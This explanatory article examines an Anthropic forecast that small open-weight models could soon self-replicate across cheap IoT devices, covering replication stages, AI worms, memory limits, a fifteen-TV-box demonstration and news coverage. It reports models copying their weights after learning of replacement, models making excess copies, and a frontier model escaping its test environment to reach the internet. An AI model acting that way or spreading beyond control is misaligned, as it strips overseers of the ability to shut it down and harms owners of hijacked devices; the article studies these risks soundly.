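# Anthropic's October 2026 forecast that small AI models could self-replicate by the end of 2026

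## What does it mean for an AI model to replicate itself?

An AI model self-replicates when it sets up a working copy of itself on another computer without a person doing the work. Researchers have usually studied this with powerful servers in mind. On 12 October 2026, two researchers at the AI company Anthropic forecast that small models might within months be able to copy themselves across much cheaper internet-of-things (IoT) devices (Zhou and Freeman, 2026, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*). IoT devices are everyday appliances with an internet connection, such as TV boxes and smart ovens.

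### Weights and inference

A language model consists almost entirely of numbers called parameters. Training adjusts these numbers until the model predicts text well, and after that they normally stay fixed. A model's size is usually given as its number of parameters, in billions (B). The parameters are stored in one or more files, called the model's weights, which contain everything the model learned in training. Anyone who copies the weights therefore has the same model, and repeated copying does not degrade it.

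A model's files can be small. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) describes putting a 1-billion-parameter model from Google on a cheap home computer with 4 GB of memory. The whole model was a single 768 MB file, about the size of a film download. It was that small because someone had "quantised" it, rounding the parameters so that most take up only 4 bits each.

A model's weights file is only data. To produce output, a machine has to run separate software that loads the parameters into memory and calculates with them, a process called inference. The model produces its output one token (a short word or part of one) at a time, and each new token requires another pass through all the parameters or a large share of them. Memory is therefore the first obstacle. If each parameter is stored in 4 bits, or half a byte, a model with 26 billion parameters needs roughly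 13 GB of memory just to hold them, and more to do the calculations. A device with 4 GB of memory cannot hold that model on its own, though it may well have enough disk space to store the file.

### From a model to an agent

A model by itself only turns text into more text. To do anything on a computer, it needs a second program, called a scaffold or harness, and the two together make an agent. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) describe this arrangement in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, a paper for the evaluation group METR. The scaffold sends the model a goal and a description of the actions it can take. The model writes the action it would take next. The scaffold carries out that action on a real or virtual machine, adds the result to the text, and sends the whole text back to the model for the next action. The loop runs until the model gets stuck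 or reports that it has finished.

An agent's performance depends on both the model and its scaffold. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared agents on a standard software engineering test. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that the best outside scaffolds in late 2024 raised the average success rate by almost 40% over the best models with only minimal scaffolding. A test result therefore applies to a model with a particular scaffold, and a better scaffold may get more out of the same weights.

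Copying the weights alone does not copy the agent. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research group Palisade, lists three things that must reach the new machine: the weights, the harness, and the prompt, which is the text that gives the agent its goal. The new machine also needs working inference software. Without the prompt, the copy would sit idle until someone typed something.

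An agent can copy itself only if it can access its weights. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model. With a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT models, users send text to the developer's servers and receive text back, but neither they nor an agent built on the model can access the weights. When Air and colleagues tested Claude and GPT agents, they had to give the agents the weights of an open model, Qwen, to install instead of their own. To replicate in the full sense, a closed model would first have to get its weights out of the developer's systems, past security meant to prevent this.

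Open-weight models do not face this obstacle. Zhou and Freeman point out that a replicator could carry its weights along or download them again from a public site. The developer cannot recall the model. AISI notes that nobody can patch weights that the developer no longer hosts, and that cheap, basic techniques can remove a model's trained habit of refusing harmful requests.

### The four stages of replication

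The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, in *AI学会“寄生繁殖”了，Anthropic用15台破电视盒子养活大模型* (2026), summarised the process that Anthropic studied as four stages:

1. The agent finds a device that it can reach over a network.
2. It gains the ability to run programs on that device.
3. It gets the model running there, on hardware it may never have met before.
4. The new copy carries on from the device and looks for the next one.

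爱范儿 called getting the model to run on a device the agent has broken into the most underestimated of the four parts, and the biggest test of a model's intelligence. Devices differ in their processors, operating systems and memory, so the agent has to choose inference software that suits the machine, find compatible versions of its components, and diagnose errors specific to that device. Any wrong decision can leave the agent in control of a device it cannot use.

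Replication differs from installation in that the new copy continues the process. Air and colleagues counted a run as a success once the copied model answered requests, and used a stricter term, chain replication, for cases where the copy went on to attack another target. Here, end-to-end replication means completing the whole sequence without help, from finding a device to having the new copy continue the process.

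Replication requires an agent to succeed at every stage, which is much harder than succeeding at any one of them. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent completes each of the four stages 80% of the time and that failures are independent. It would then complete all four in 0.8⁴, or about 41%, of attempts, and three generations in a row in about 7%. Real agents can improve their odds by retrying after a failure, and their failures may not be independent, since one weakness can spoil several stages. Still, an agent can score high on each stage and low on the whole. AISI's *RepliBench*, which tests the components separately, treats failure on them as evidence that a model cannot replicate, but success on all of them does not guarantee that it can.

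RepliBench also divides the problem differently, into four components: obtaining the weights, obtaining money or computing power, deploying copies onto new machines, and persistence, which means keeping access to those machines and staying out of human control for long periods. Much of this suits an agent that rents its computers and so must open accounts, pay bills and pass identity checks. An agent that takes over other people's TV boxes doesn't pay for them. But it does need persistence, which the four-stage list omits, because a copy is of little use if it disappears when the owner unplugs the box.

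### How a worm with a model differs from an ordinary worm

Programs that copy themselves are old. A worm is one that copies itself from one computer to another without human input. The WannaCry worm of 2017 had no intelligence, yet within days it encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems and disrupted the UK's National Health Service (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, 2026). The programmer of an ordinary worm decides in advance which software flaws it will exploit, and the worm tries those on every machine it reaches. It fails on machines without those flaws, and it stops spreading once enough owners have installed the fixes.

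Guan and colleagues contrast this "encoded logic" with the "generated logic" of a worm that uses a language model. Such a worm examines each target, works out an approach on the spot, and tries something else if that fails, so fixing one flaw may still leave it other ways in. This flexibility also matters after the break-in, because a worm that must install large software that is hard to set up on an unknown machine cannot rely on a fixed list of steps. Zhou and Freeman drew the same contrast when they wrote that a replicator, unlike non-AI malware, could figure out unfamiliar devices by itself.

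This flexibility requires a language model, which is far larger than a classic worm. The weights of the largest models take up hundreds of gigabytes. Experts who spoke to Live Science for *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* thought that moving so much data through a monitored company network would probably attract attention. Guan and colleagues partly avoided the problem in their experimental worm by running its model only on machines with a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip best suited to inference. Weaker devices that the worm had reached sent requests to those machines. Anthropic's forecast concerns a weight-based replicator, a self-spreading program that takes a model's weights with it and runs the model on the devices it reaches. In the forecast those devices are cheap, and the replicator would have no powerful machines to rely on.

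The term "AI worm" sometimes also refers to prompts that researchers have built to spread from one AI email assistant to the next. Air and colleagues class this as a different threat, because only the text spreads. The models stay on their usual servers, where their operators can still shut them down.

### Autonomous replication and adaptation

The larger worry is called autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA), in which a model deploys and spreads itself, and adjusts to obstacles, without human control. Under the demanding definition that Kinniment and colleagues gave in 2023, a system is capable of ARA to the extent that it can earn money, use its resources to get more computing power, install its weights and scaffold on new machines and improve both, and notice when a strategy is failing and switch to another. They deliberately excluded the theft of weights so that the threshold would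 still be informative if a model's weights had already leaked.

Zhou and Freeman use the term more loosely, for a model that deploys and propagates itself without human control. A replicator running on hijacked appliances would not need to earn money or improve its own scaffold, so it could spread as they forecast while falling well short of ARA as METR defined it.

The ability to self-replicate is worth watching, along with the harm a model might do with it, because it undermines the usual ways of limiting harm. A developer can monitor, restrict or turn off a hosted model that misbehaves, because it runs in known places. But the developer doesn't know where copies on strangers' machines are running, and Air and colleagues write that "every copy must be disabled." Somebody has to find the copies first, and any that survive may start the process again. AISI warns in its account of RepliBench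 that such capabilities may be especially difficult to reverse, although the harm it foresees ranges widely, from something like a malignant spam bot to costly cyberattacks.

Kinniment and colleagues also argued that self-replication makes it harder to put a limit on the harm a model could do. Safety testers normally measure what a model can do with limited time and resources. If a model can multiply out of reach, they have to consider what thousands or millions of copies could do over years, perhaps while buying more computing power or training better successors. Even crude activities such as blackmail could do serious harm at that scale. The argument is strongest for capable models with plenty of hardware. A few hundred slow copies on TV boxes would be hard to remove, but it is much less clear that their potential harm would be hard to limit in advance.

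AI companies' safety policies have not treated autonomous replication consistently. Anthropic's policy at first listed it among the abilities that would trigger stricter safeguards. According to Air and colleagues, the 2024 version demoted it to a "checkpoint" and the 2026 version dropped it from the thresholds for those safeguards, while OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer holds up a model's release.

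### Ability, instruction and initiative

Reports of AI models "replicating themselves" conflate three different findings: that a model can replicate itself, that it does so when told to, and that it does so without being asked.

Most tests measure whether a model can replicate itself when instructed to. Air and colleagues prompted their agents to break into a target and set up a copy there. One Qwen model still refused in 77 of 124 runs, and the published success rates exclude the refusals. Kinniment and colleagues rewrote their agents' refusals so that the task could continue, because they were measuring ability rather than inclination. That is a sensible choice when anyone can remove the refusals from an open-weight model, but it means the results are not evidence that the agents would try to escape without being told to.

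To test whether a model will replicate on its own initiative, researchers give it a task that never mentions replication. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes such tests, and *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to 21 models. In one scenario, the agent had to keep an online service fast while demand rose and fell, and it could add copies of itself to share the load. Qwen-2.5-72b-instruct and Claude Sonnet 4 both created copies in all ten of their trials. They would have scored the same on ability alone, but the Qwen model made more copies than the job required in every trial, and the Claude model never did.

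Over half of the models in that study showed a marked tendency to make too many copies. This is a failure of restraint, but milder than what people fear, because the agents had permission to use the machines and adding some copies was the right answer to the problem. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, found no evidence yet of models attempting to replicate spontaneously. However, Air and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server after learning that they would be replaced. The disagreement is partly over what counts as spontaneous, since an experimenter who arranges a threat to the model gives it a reason to copy itself without telling it to.

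Anthropic's forecast is about whether small models will be able to replicate themselves. It does not depend on a model deciding to escape, because a person could tell it to replicate and would need to do so only once. In one Palisade experiment, the researchers gave a single prompt to an agent on the first machine. Each agent then passed the prompt on along with the weights, and no human intervened until the researchers ended the run after three copies.

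## What exactly did Anthropic forecast, and how was it reported?

William Zhou and Daniel Freeman published the forecast on Anthropic's website on 12 October, under the name of the company's Frontier Red Team. A red team looks for weaknesses in a system by testing it as an opponent might. According to Anthropic's introductory page, *Frontier Red Team*, the group works to find out what AI systems can already do, anticipate what comes next, and give decision-makers evidence of emerging risks. Forecasting and early warning are therefore part of its ordinary work.

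### Three statements, one date

The forecast takes up a few sentences at the top of the post. It consists of three statements:

1. Small models "may be months away from being capable enough" to copy themselves across IoT devices that anyone can buy.
2. If small models keep improving "at their historical rate", they will "match this capability level" by the end of 2026.
3. "Small weight-based replicators may be possible soon after."

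Zhou and Freeman give a date only in their statement about small models matching a capability level. In the sentence just before it, they report that "GLM-5.2 and stronger models" can replicate end to end in their simplified evaluations. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and it is larger than the models in the forecast, which have 30 billion parameters or fewer. The dated statement therefore means that if small models keep improving as fast as they have so far, by 31 December 2026 they will do as well as GLM-5.2 does in Anthropic's simplified evaluations.

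That is a claim about ability in a particular kind of test. The devices that GLM-5.2 reached were imitations running on cloud machines, and no login protected them. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) adds that the model directing the copying ran on a separate server, because the imitation devices were too small for it. Zhou and Freeman call the result an upper bound on success in the real world. A small model could therefore match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 and still be unable to spread across real TV boxes.

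The "if" also makes the forecast conditional, since Zhou and Freeman do not assert that small models will keep improving at the old rate. If progress slowed in November and no small model came near GLM-5.2 by January, the forecast would not, strictly speaking, have failed. This makes it too hard to refute, because any shortfall can be explained by a drop in the rate. It still seems fair to hold the forecasters to their date, because people who extend a trend and offer no alternative presumably think the trend is more likely than not to continue.

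Apart from its condition, the sentence is a firm prediction that small models "will" match the level. The Dispute Index reports that Zhou and Freeman also call the year-end date a rough estimate. Anyone who reads only the summary at the top gets a firmer claim.

The forecast for replicators is later and more tentative. "May be possible" is a claim about what somebody could build, not about what will exist. "Soon after" gives no date, and if small models took until late December to match GLM-5.2, it would point to some time in 2027. A delay makes sense because a weight-based replicator has to run its model on the devices it takes over, which GLM-5.2 did not have to do in the test.

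The opening statement, that small models may be months away, is the broadest of the three and the only one that mentions real products, such as smart ovens and off-brand Android TV boxes. It has no date or stated condition, and "months" could mean three or eleven. None of the three statements forecasts that small models will be able to copy themselves across smart ovens by the end of 2026, though readers could easily infer this by combining the opening statement with the year-end date, which was 80 days after 12 October. The three statements are consistent if the "months" extend past the end of the year, into the period that Zhou and Freeman call "soon after".

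Anthropic's own title and page description made the forecast easier to misread. The title, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, omits "small" and, read by itself, is about what models can do now. Anthropic's one-line description for search engines and link previews includes "small", but it has "only months away" where the post has "months away".

### What the forecast left out

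Zhou and Freeman did not predict an outbreak or give a date for one. They write that a replicator "would be challenging to shut down" and that the number of copies might take days to double. Both remarks are hypothetical, since no full replicator existed when they wrote. Saxton quotes their sentence "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". The Chinese news portal 凤凰网 translated much of the post's summary and introduction in *Anthropic报告：小型AI模型或数月内可自我复制* (2026). The article includes the statement that no such program exists yet, along with a caution that the form autonomous replication will eventually take is uncertain.

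All three statements are about a model's ability to spread. They don't predict that a model would decide to, although the word "rogue" may suggest it. The forecast also isn't about AI that makes itself more intelligent, which the Dispute Index notes is a different question from copying a model to new hardware.

According to ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026), the post advises hardening computer systems against replicators, but also tells readers to "prepare to deal with a world where they are here to stay". This second piece of advice goes further than the rest of the post. It is hard to imagine it coming from anyone who thought replicators unlikely, although people can prepare for things they don't expect. It shows that Zhou and Freeman take the prospect seriously, but it doesn't add a date or a probability to the forecast.

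### The reports of 13 October

Several news organisations reported the forecast within a day. Outlets including a Pakistani newspaper and an American radio station reprinted Reuters' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* (2026). ABC News used several of the same sentences almost word for word. Nolan's *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (2026), in the business magazine Fortune, described the experiments at more length and quoted a critic. Euronews also covered the forecast in *Anthropic warns AI models will soon self-replicate on their own* (2026), as did the technology site The Next Web in Stanciuc's *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices* (2026).

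| Source | "Small" models in the headline? | Wording of the headline | Claim about the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and Freeman | No | "may be capable of self-replicating" | Small models match GLM-5.2's level, if they improve at their historical rate |
| Reuters | No | "may soon self-replicate" | Small models are able to replicate, if they improve at their historical rate |
| ABC News | No | "could soon copy themselves" | Small models might be able to replicate |
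| Nolan | Yes | "could soon copy themselves" | Anthropic expects the gap to close; a small model could match GLM-5.2 |
| Euronews | No | "will soon self-replicate" | None in the headline |
| Stanciuc | Yes | "may soon copy themselves" | None in the headline |

Reuters kept the forecast's condition but changed its conclusion, writing that if small models improved at their historical rate, they "would be able to ...". The paraphrase is fairly close, since the level in question is the ability to replicate end to end, but it omits the simplified test that defines that level. Reuters mentioned the simplified tests a few paragraphs earlier, so a careful reader could make the connection.

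The end of the same sentence is worse, because Reuters describes small weight-based replicators as "following suit soon after". This drops "may be possible" and turns a claim about what somebody could build into a prediction of what will appear. Reuters also wrote that replicators could work out unfamiliar devices on their own, "targeting data center processors". Zhou and Freeman do call those processors a high-value target, but the point of the whole post is that a replicator would not strictly need them.

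ABC News repeated Reuters' sentence about the end of the year and dropped the condition, writing that small models "might be able to autonomously replicate" by then. The word "might" tells readers that the outcome is uncertain, but not what it depends on. ABC News also left out GLM-5.2 and the fact that the tests were simplified, so readers could not work out the original meaning from its report. Its wording is so close to Reuters' that the two reports should not count as separate readings of the post on this point.

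Nolan gives the date twice, more strongly the first time. Near the top of the article, Nolan writes that small models can handle many of the steps but not the whole process, and that Anthropic "expects this gap to close by the end of this year", which turns a conditional into a plain expectation. Further down, Nolan explains that the researchers tracked how quickly small models had improved and estimated that one "could match GLM-5.2" by the end of 2026. This is the most faithful of the year-end sentences in the table because it keeps the comparison with GLM-5.2 and includes the basis for the date.

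Reuters and Euronews left "small" out of their headlines, and ABC News used it only to describe the devices. The omission changes the news, because larger models could already complete the process in Anthropic's simplified tests, and Palisade's agents had already passed a model along a chain of machines. Zhou and Freeman added that models small enough for cheap appliances might soon do the same. In Reuters' defence, the post's own title also lacks the word, and Reuters did include "soon".

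Euronews' headline differs most from the post. The word "will" removes both the hedge and the condition. "On their own" can mean that the model gets no help along the way, which fits the post, or that it starts without being asked, which does not. Nolan reported that the researchers in Anthropic's test had given the program the task of spreading.

Stanciuc's headline kept both "small" and "may", but like most of the others it was about models copying themselves, whereas Zhou and Freeman wrote about models becoming capable of it. Of the five news headlines, only the one above Nolan's article referred to that capability, with the wording that small models "could soon be able to copy themselves".

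Some of the changes in meaning came after the first reports, as editors shortened them further. Zhou and Freeman wrote that small models can already complete "many of the individual steps" of replication. In Reuters' story this became "the many steps needed for replication", which readers could take to mean all of them. The Express Tribune, a Pakistani newspaper, then printed the Reuters story and added above it that small models "could replicate, but struggled to complete the entire process". That line contradicts itself, since a model that cannot complete the process cannot yet replicate.

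Translation also introduced small errors. 凤凰网 kept the condition, the word "small" and the simplified evaluations, so its account of the forecast is one of the fullest. But it wrote that replicators might become a reality soon after the end of the year, whereas the post said only that they might become possible. Its headline also said the models can do 推理, a Chinese word that can mean either inference or reasoning. Zhou and Freeman had reported only that a 9-billion-parameter model got inference running on most of the hardware they tried, which is a software installation task.

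Critics were often responding to the shortened version. Nolan quotes Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, who summed up the claim as "AI models can self-replicate and spread like worms without datacenter infrastructure" and rejected it. His summary is about the present and models of any size, much as the post's title is. Zhou and Freeman agree that no full replicator exists, so this part of his objection does not count against the forecast. His complaint that the experiment was "engineered to succeed" is relevant to the forecast, because the experiment sets the level that small models are supposed to reach. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, interpreted the post more in line with its wording. The Dispute Index reports that he called it a reminder to watch for capability thresholds.

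## Why did the forecast concern small models and not frontier ones?

Zhou and Freeman's forecast covers only models with 30 billion parameters or fewer, although much more capable models existed in October 2026. They singled out small models because a small open-weight model can run on cheap devices that nobody watches. The most capable models, called frontier models, usually need a data centre, whose operator can watch them and switch them off.

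### Who can switch a model off

According to Nolan, recent worry about AI escaping human control has mostly centred on frontier models such as OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Mythos. Some frontier models reportedly have more than 5 trillion parameters. Models of that size have to run in data centres, where their developers can more easily monitor them and shut them down. The open-weight models in the forecast may have only a few billion parameters, and no company controls where they run.

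A replicator running on TV boxes needs a model that is both small and open-weight. GLM-5.2 has open weights, but running it requires powerful hardware, and the owner of that hardware can turn it off. A small closed model might fit on household devices, but somebody would first have to steal its weights.

The argument also depends on the devices being easy to take over. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 警告*, reports that the researchers chose connected appliances because their security is generally weak. One example, cited by Stanciuc, is Kimwolf, a botnet (a large group of compromised devices controlled together) that infected more than two million devices, most of them off-brand Android TV boxes. According to 虎嗅网's *AI安全的漏洞，可能就在你家* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, owners may go years without checking their routers, TV boxes and cameras, and manufacturers are slow to update the software.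 These devices also stay online day and night, and hardly anyone would investigate why a TV box was busy, as data centre staff would with an expensive processor.

*What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (Bonifacic, 2026), published in the technology magazine Engadget, calls the threat "less novel than it seems". That is fair as far as the devices are concerned, because criminals controlled millions of TV boxes with ordinary malware, without a language model. A capable model running on the boxes themselves would be new.

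A weight-based replicator would be harder to shut down than an ordinary botnet. Criminals usually control a botnet from a limited number of servers, and investigators who seize those servers can leave the infected devices without instructions. A weight-based replicator would carry its own decision-making with it. Zhou and Freeman write that there would be "no centralized point to shut off". People could still unplug individual devices, but the devices would belong to a very large number of owners, most of whom would have no idea that anything was wrong.

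### How much memory a model needs

Memory limits which models can run on such devices. A model stored at 4 bits per parameter needs half a gigabyte for every billion parameters. The TV boxes that Zhou and Freeman bought had 4 GB of memory each.

| Model | Parameters | Memory at 4 bits | 4 GB boxes needed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model on Saxton's home computer | 1B | 0.5 GB | 1 |
| The model that set up inference in Anthropic's hardware test | 9B | 4.5 GB | 2 |
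| The model that ran on the TV boxes | 26B | 13 GB | 4 |
| The largest model the forecast covers | 30B | 15 GB | 4 |
| A frontier model of the size Nolan mentions | 5,000B | 2,500 GB | 625 |

The last column is a minimum because it assumes that the parameters can fill a box's whole memory, but the operating system and the calculations need some of it too. The rule of half a gigabyte per billion parameters is also low, since it gives 500 MB for Saxton's 768 MB file.

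Even with generous allowances, the last two rows differ greatly. A 30-billion-parameter model needs a handful of boxes, while a 5-trillion-parameter model would fill the memory of 625, leaving none for the boxes' own software. In a data centre, the larger model would need at least 32 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which have 80 GB of memory each. Few people outside a data centre have 32 linked H100s, and their owner would probably notice if they were diverted from their usual work.

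The 30-billion-parameter limit is best understood as a convenient cutoff, since the table shows no natural boundary there. A 40-billion-parameter model would need five boxes instead of four, which would hardly change the argument. Models of either size fit on a few cheap devices and are well below the size that requires special hardware.

A model can also be too small to be useful to a replicator. Stegmüller's *Lokales KI-Modell* reports that Google offers a version of its Gemma 4 E2B for Pixel 10 phones as a 3.11 GB package. That would leave less than 1 GB of a TV box's memory for everything else, so it is close to the most that one box could hold. Models that fit on a single cheap device are still unreliable at simple jobs. Saxton gave the 1-billion-parameter model three rules and a list of three household devices it was allowed to control. It followed the rules and converted "about a third"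 into 33, but then switched on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. This was one person's informal trial of one very small model. Still, a model that makes this kind of mistake is far from being able to diagnose a failed software installation on an unfamiliar machine.

A replicator on cheap boxes therefore needs a model small enough to fit on a few of them and capable enough to do the work. The boxes in people's homes change slowly, but developers keep getting more ability out of the same amount of memory. Google released its 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model in April 2026 for higher-end devices with dedicated AI chips. In June it added a 12-billion-parameter model for laptops with at least 16 GB of memory. *Google's latest on-device AI model is custom-made for your laptop* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the newer model performs close to the larger one on benchmarks.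 At 4 bits per parameter, the memory needed for the weights fell from 13 GB to 6 GB in about two months. Similar benchmark scores don't guarantee similar performance on long tasks such as replication. But the example shows why Zhou and Freeman could forecast a change from progress in models alone, since the forecast can come true without better TV boxes.

### The fifteen TV boxes

The researchers bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes to test whether cheap hardware could run a fairly capable model at all. The boxes cost about $55 each, or roughly $825 in total. They networked the boxes locally and ran Google's Gemma4-26B-A4B across them. No single box had enough memory for the model, but together they had 60 GB. The model ran at 0.39 tokens per second.

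A model can be divided in this way because its parameters are arranged in layers that run one after another. For each token, a layer receives a list of numbers representing the text so far, does calculations on it using only its own parameters, and passes a new list to the next layer. Different machines can therefore hold different layers, as long as each machine can send its results to the next. These results are much smaller than the parameters, which stay where they are.

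量子位's *Claude团队又搞事*, a Chinese report on the post, says each box in the demonstration ran two layers, so the fifteen boxes held 30 layers in total. If each parameter took up 4 bits, each box would have needed less than 1 GB for its share. 新智元's *Anthropic惊人预警* compares the arrangement to an assembly line, with data passing from the first box to the fifteenth, which outputs the result.

Adding boxes makes room for a larger model, as the assembly-line comparison shows, but it doesn't make the model write faster. A factory's line is fast because every station works on a different item at the same time. A language model writing a single answer can't work this way. Each new token depends on the one before it, so the first box can't start on the second token until the last box has finished the first. At any moment one box is working and the other 14 are waiting. The group could use its idle boxes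 to work on several separate texts at once, but this wouldn't finish any single text sooner.

The boxes' processors are also weak, and every hand-over between boxes takes time. The choice of model helped somewhat. The "A4B" in its name means that only about 4 billion of its 26 billion parameters are active for any one token. This design, called a mixture of experts, divides many of the parameters into groups and uses a few groups at a time. It needs less than a sixth of the calculation of a conventional model of the same size, which would have run even more slowly on the boxes. All 26 billion parameters still have to be in memory, however, because the next token may need different groups.

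At 0.39 tokens per second, an answer of 1,000 tokens, or around 750 English words, takes about 43 minutes. An agent installing software on an unfamiliar machine writes far more than that, because it has to issue instructions, read the results and try again after errors. 虎嗅网 puts a single installation at 71 to 150 hours at this speed, or about three to six days, which corresponds to roughly 100,000 to 210,000 tokens. This is consistent with Zhou and Freeman's remark that the number of copies might take days to double.

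A frontier model could conceivably run on TV boxes, but it would be too slow to achieve much. In the demonstration, each box added about 0.17 seconds to the time needed to generate a token. At that rate, a 5-trillion-parameter model spread across 625 boxes would take 107 seconds per token and about 30 hours to write a 1,000-token answer. An installation that took the demonstration's 15 boxes three days would take the 625 boxes four months. These estimates are rough and probably optimistic, since each box would have to hold several times as many parameters as in the demonstration.

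It would also be fragile, because a model spread over several machines stops if any one of them drops out, unless another machine holds the same layers. If each box were available 99% of the time and failed independently, all 15 would be available together 86% of the time, but all 625 only 0.2% of the time. Even the small model has this weakness, since a group of 15 that lost a member would stop working until it found a replacement. 量子位 writes that unplugging any one box would not disturb the network, but that is true only of a botnet with millions of boxes, not of each group within it. The demonstration didn't have to deal with owners who turn off the television at night, and its boxes were all on one local network, whereas few homes contain 15 of them.

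### What the demonstration established

量子位 reports that the researchers divided the model and put it on the boxes by hand. The demonstration shows that the hardware can run a 26-billion-parameter model. It does not show that a model can replicate, because no model found the boxes, gained access to them or installed anything on them.

In the separate replication test, GLM-5.2 installed a different model, with 8 billion parameters, on imitation devices. No model divided itself among real TV boxes in either experiment. That would be harder than installing a model on a single computer, since the agent would have to control many devices at once, put the right layers on each and get them to work together. *Small AI Models Could Soon Self-Replicate on IoT Devices, Anthropic Warns* (Kovacs, 2026), an article in the trade publication SecurityWeek, distinguishes running models from spreading them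 in its summary, which says that cheap TV boxes "can run capable AI models", while small models "may soon" be able to spread across them.

The demonstration is convincing evidence about hardware, partly because others have run the same model on old, cheap equipment. Four months earlier, *Running Gemma 4 26B at 5 tokens/sec on a 13-year-old Xeon* (Findley, 2026) described running it on a 2013 storage server that had no GPU and cost less than $300, little more than a third of the total price of the TV boxes. The server generated about 5.2 tokens per second, 13 times as fast as the TV boxes, so a 1,000-token answer would take just over three minutes. It also stored the parameters at about 8 bits each instead of 4, which takes twice the memory but loses less accuracy.

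TV boxes are relevant because so many of them are already online and poorly protected, not because buying 15 of them is a sensible way to run Gemma 4 cheaply. As Findley's server suggests, there are also machines between a TV box and a data centre, such as old office servers, desktop computers and gaming machines. Many of these could run a small model on their own, faster than the boxes and without dividing it. Zhou and Freeman tested hardware near the bottom of this range. If a 26-billion-parameter model can run there, most better machines also have enough memory and processing power to run it, though they may have better security too.

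### The case for worrying about large models

Zhou and Freeman remark that data-centre processors would be a high-value target, which is a reason to doubt the emphasis on household devices. Stanciuc reports that even a botnet the size of Kimwolf would have only about as much computing power as 40 H100 chips, so one modest break-in at a data centre could give a replicator more computing power than two million TV boxes.

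Besides computing power, a replicator needs to avoid being shut down. It would run fast on stolen data-centre chips until somebody noticed and the operator could cut it off, whereas on TV boxes it would run very slowly but might last. Small models can use either kind of hardware, while the largest ones can use only data-centre chips. The argument for small models therefore shows that guarding data centres would not be enough to prevent a replicator, though it doesn't show that one is most likely to appear on devices in people's homes.

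Ability is a more serious objection, because larger models are generally better at the tasks that replication involves. In the Palisade tests, Air and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts, against 33% for the much smaller Qwen3.6-27B, although the Claude agent was copying an open Qwen model and not itself. Findley's account gives a small example of the same difference. The software for running Gemma 4 would not start on the old server because it relied on processor instructions that the server's chips lacked. A free model nearly solved the problem but failed, and Claude took over the half-finished work. Getting a model to run on unfamiliar hardware is the stage of replication that depends most on the model's intelligence.

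If a frontier model stayed in its data centre and directed small copies elsewhere, its developer could end the process by cutting it off, unless the copies could self-replicate on their own. Frontier models are currently better at self-replication, but their size makes it hard for them to leave their data centres. Small open-weight models can run almost anywhere but struggle to complete the whole process, and Zhou and Freeman's forecast is about when they will be able to.

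The argument also assumes that data centre operators have their models under control. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* describes an incident that gives reason for caution. Anthropic said that a preview version of Claude Mythos, a frontier model, escaped its closed test environment, hacked its way to internet access and sent a message. Escaping a test environment is a much smaller step than getting a model's weights out of the company, and Anthropic could still have turned the model off. But an operator who can stop a model may not notice in time that it needs stopping. As long as monitoring is imperfect, the difference between frontier and small models is one of degree.

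### Anthropic's commercial interest

Anthropic sells access to closed models, which compete with open-weight models. A warning that small open models could get out of control is convenient for Anthropic, because it would gain if customers or governments came to distrust open weights. The Dispute Index summarises a different criticism. The AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Brandon Vigliarolo of The Register raised objections to the experiments themselves, similar to Kurtzer's. Vigliarolo's article ran under a headline about Anthropic conjuring up a threat to stoke fears, which accuses the company of scaremongering rather than of trying to hold back open-weight rivals. Futurism had earlier made a similar accusation, "AI fearmongering-as-hype", about Mythos, one of Anthropic's own closed models.

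Anthropic's commercial interest is a good reason to check its argument for concentrating on small models, and most of that argument can be checked without relying on Anthropic. Anyone can repeat the memory arithmetic. Findley ran the same model on cheap hardware before the post appeared, and Kimwolf had already shown how easily attackers could take over TV boxes. Readers have to take Anthropic's word for the speed of the 15 boxes, but the argument would still hold if the true figure were somewhat higher or lower. The post's advice, as 杨 reports it, is to protect computer systems better so that replicators can't spread as easily, which makers and users of open-weight models could also support.

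## What could the models do in Anthropic's tests?

The test on 15 TV boxes showed that cheap hardware can run a fairly capable model once people have installed it. In other tests, Zhou and Freeman looked at whether a model could install and spread itself. A small model did fairly well at one stage of replication, which it attempted with and without help. Several models attempted the whole sequence of stages on a closed network. Of the open-weight models, only GLM-5.2 completed it, and that model is too large for the devices in the forecast.

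| Test | Model doing the work | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Installing a model on nine types of hardware | Qwen3.5-9B | Model running on eight of the nine |
| Installing a model, with material left by earlier attempts | Qwen3.5-9B | 45% success in the first generation, 61% to 84% in later ones |
| Installing a model, with a stronger model as adviser | Qwen3.5-9B, advised by Claude Opus 4.8 | No reported benefit |
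| Spreading across eight imitation Android devices | GLM-5.2 | All eight devices in four of five trials, seven in the other |
| Spreading across eight imitation Android devices | Smaller open-weight models | Single steps completed, but not the whole sequence |

### Installing a model on unfamiliar hardware

The hardware test covered only the third of the four stages, getting a model to run on a machine that the agent already controls. The agent used Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. 量子位 names three of them: a Mac, a Jetson Nano (a small, low-power computer board from Nvidia) and a machine with an RTX 4090 (a powerful gaming graphics card).

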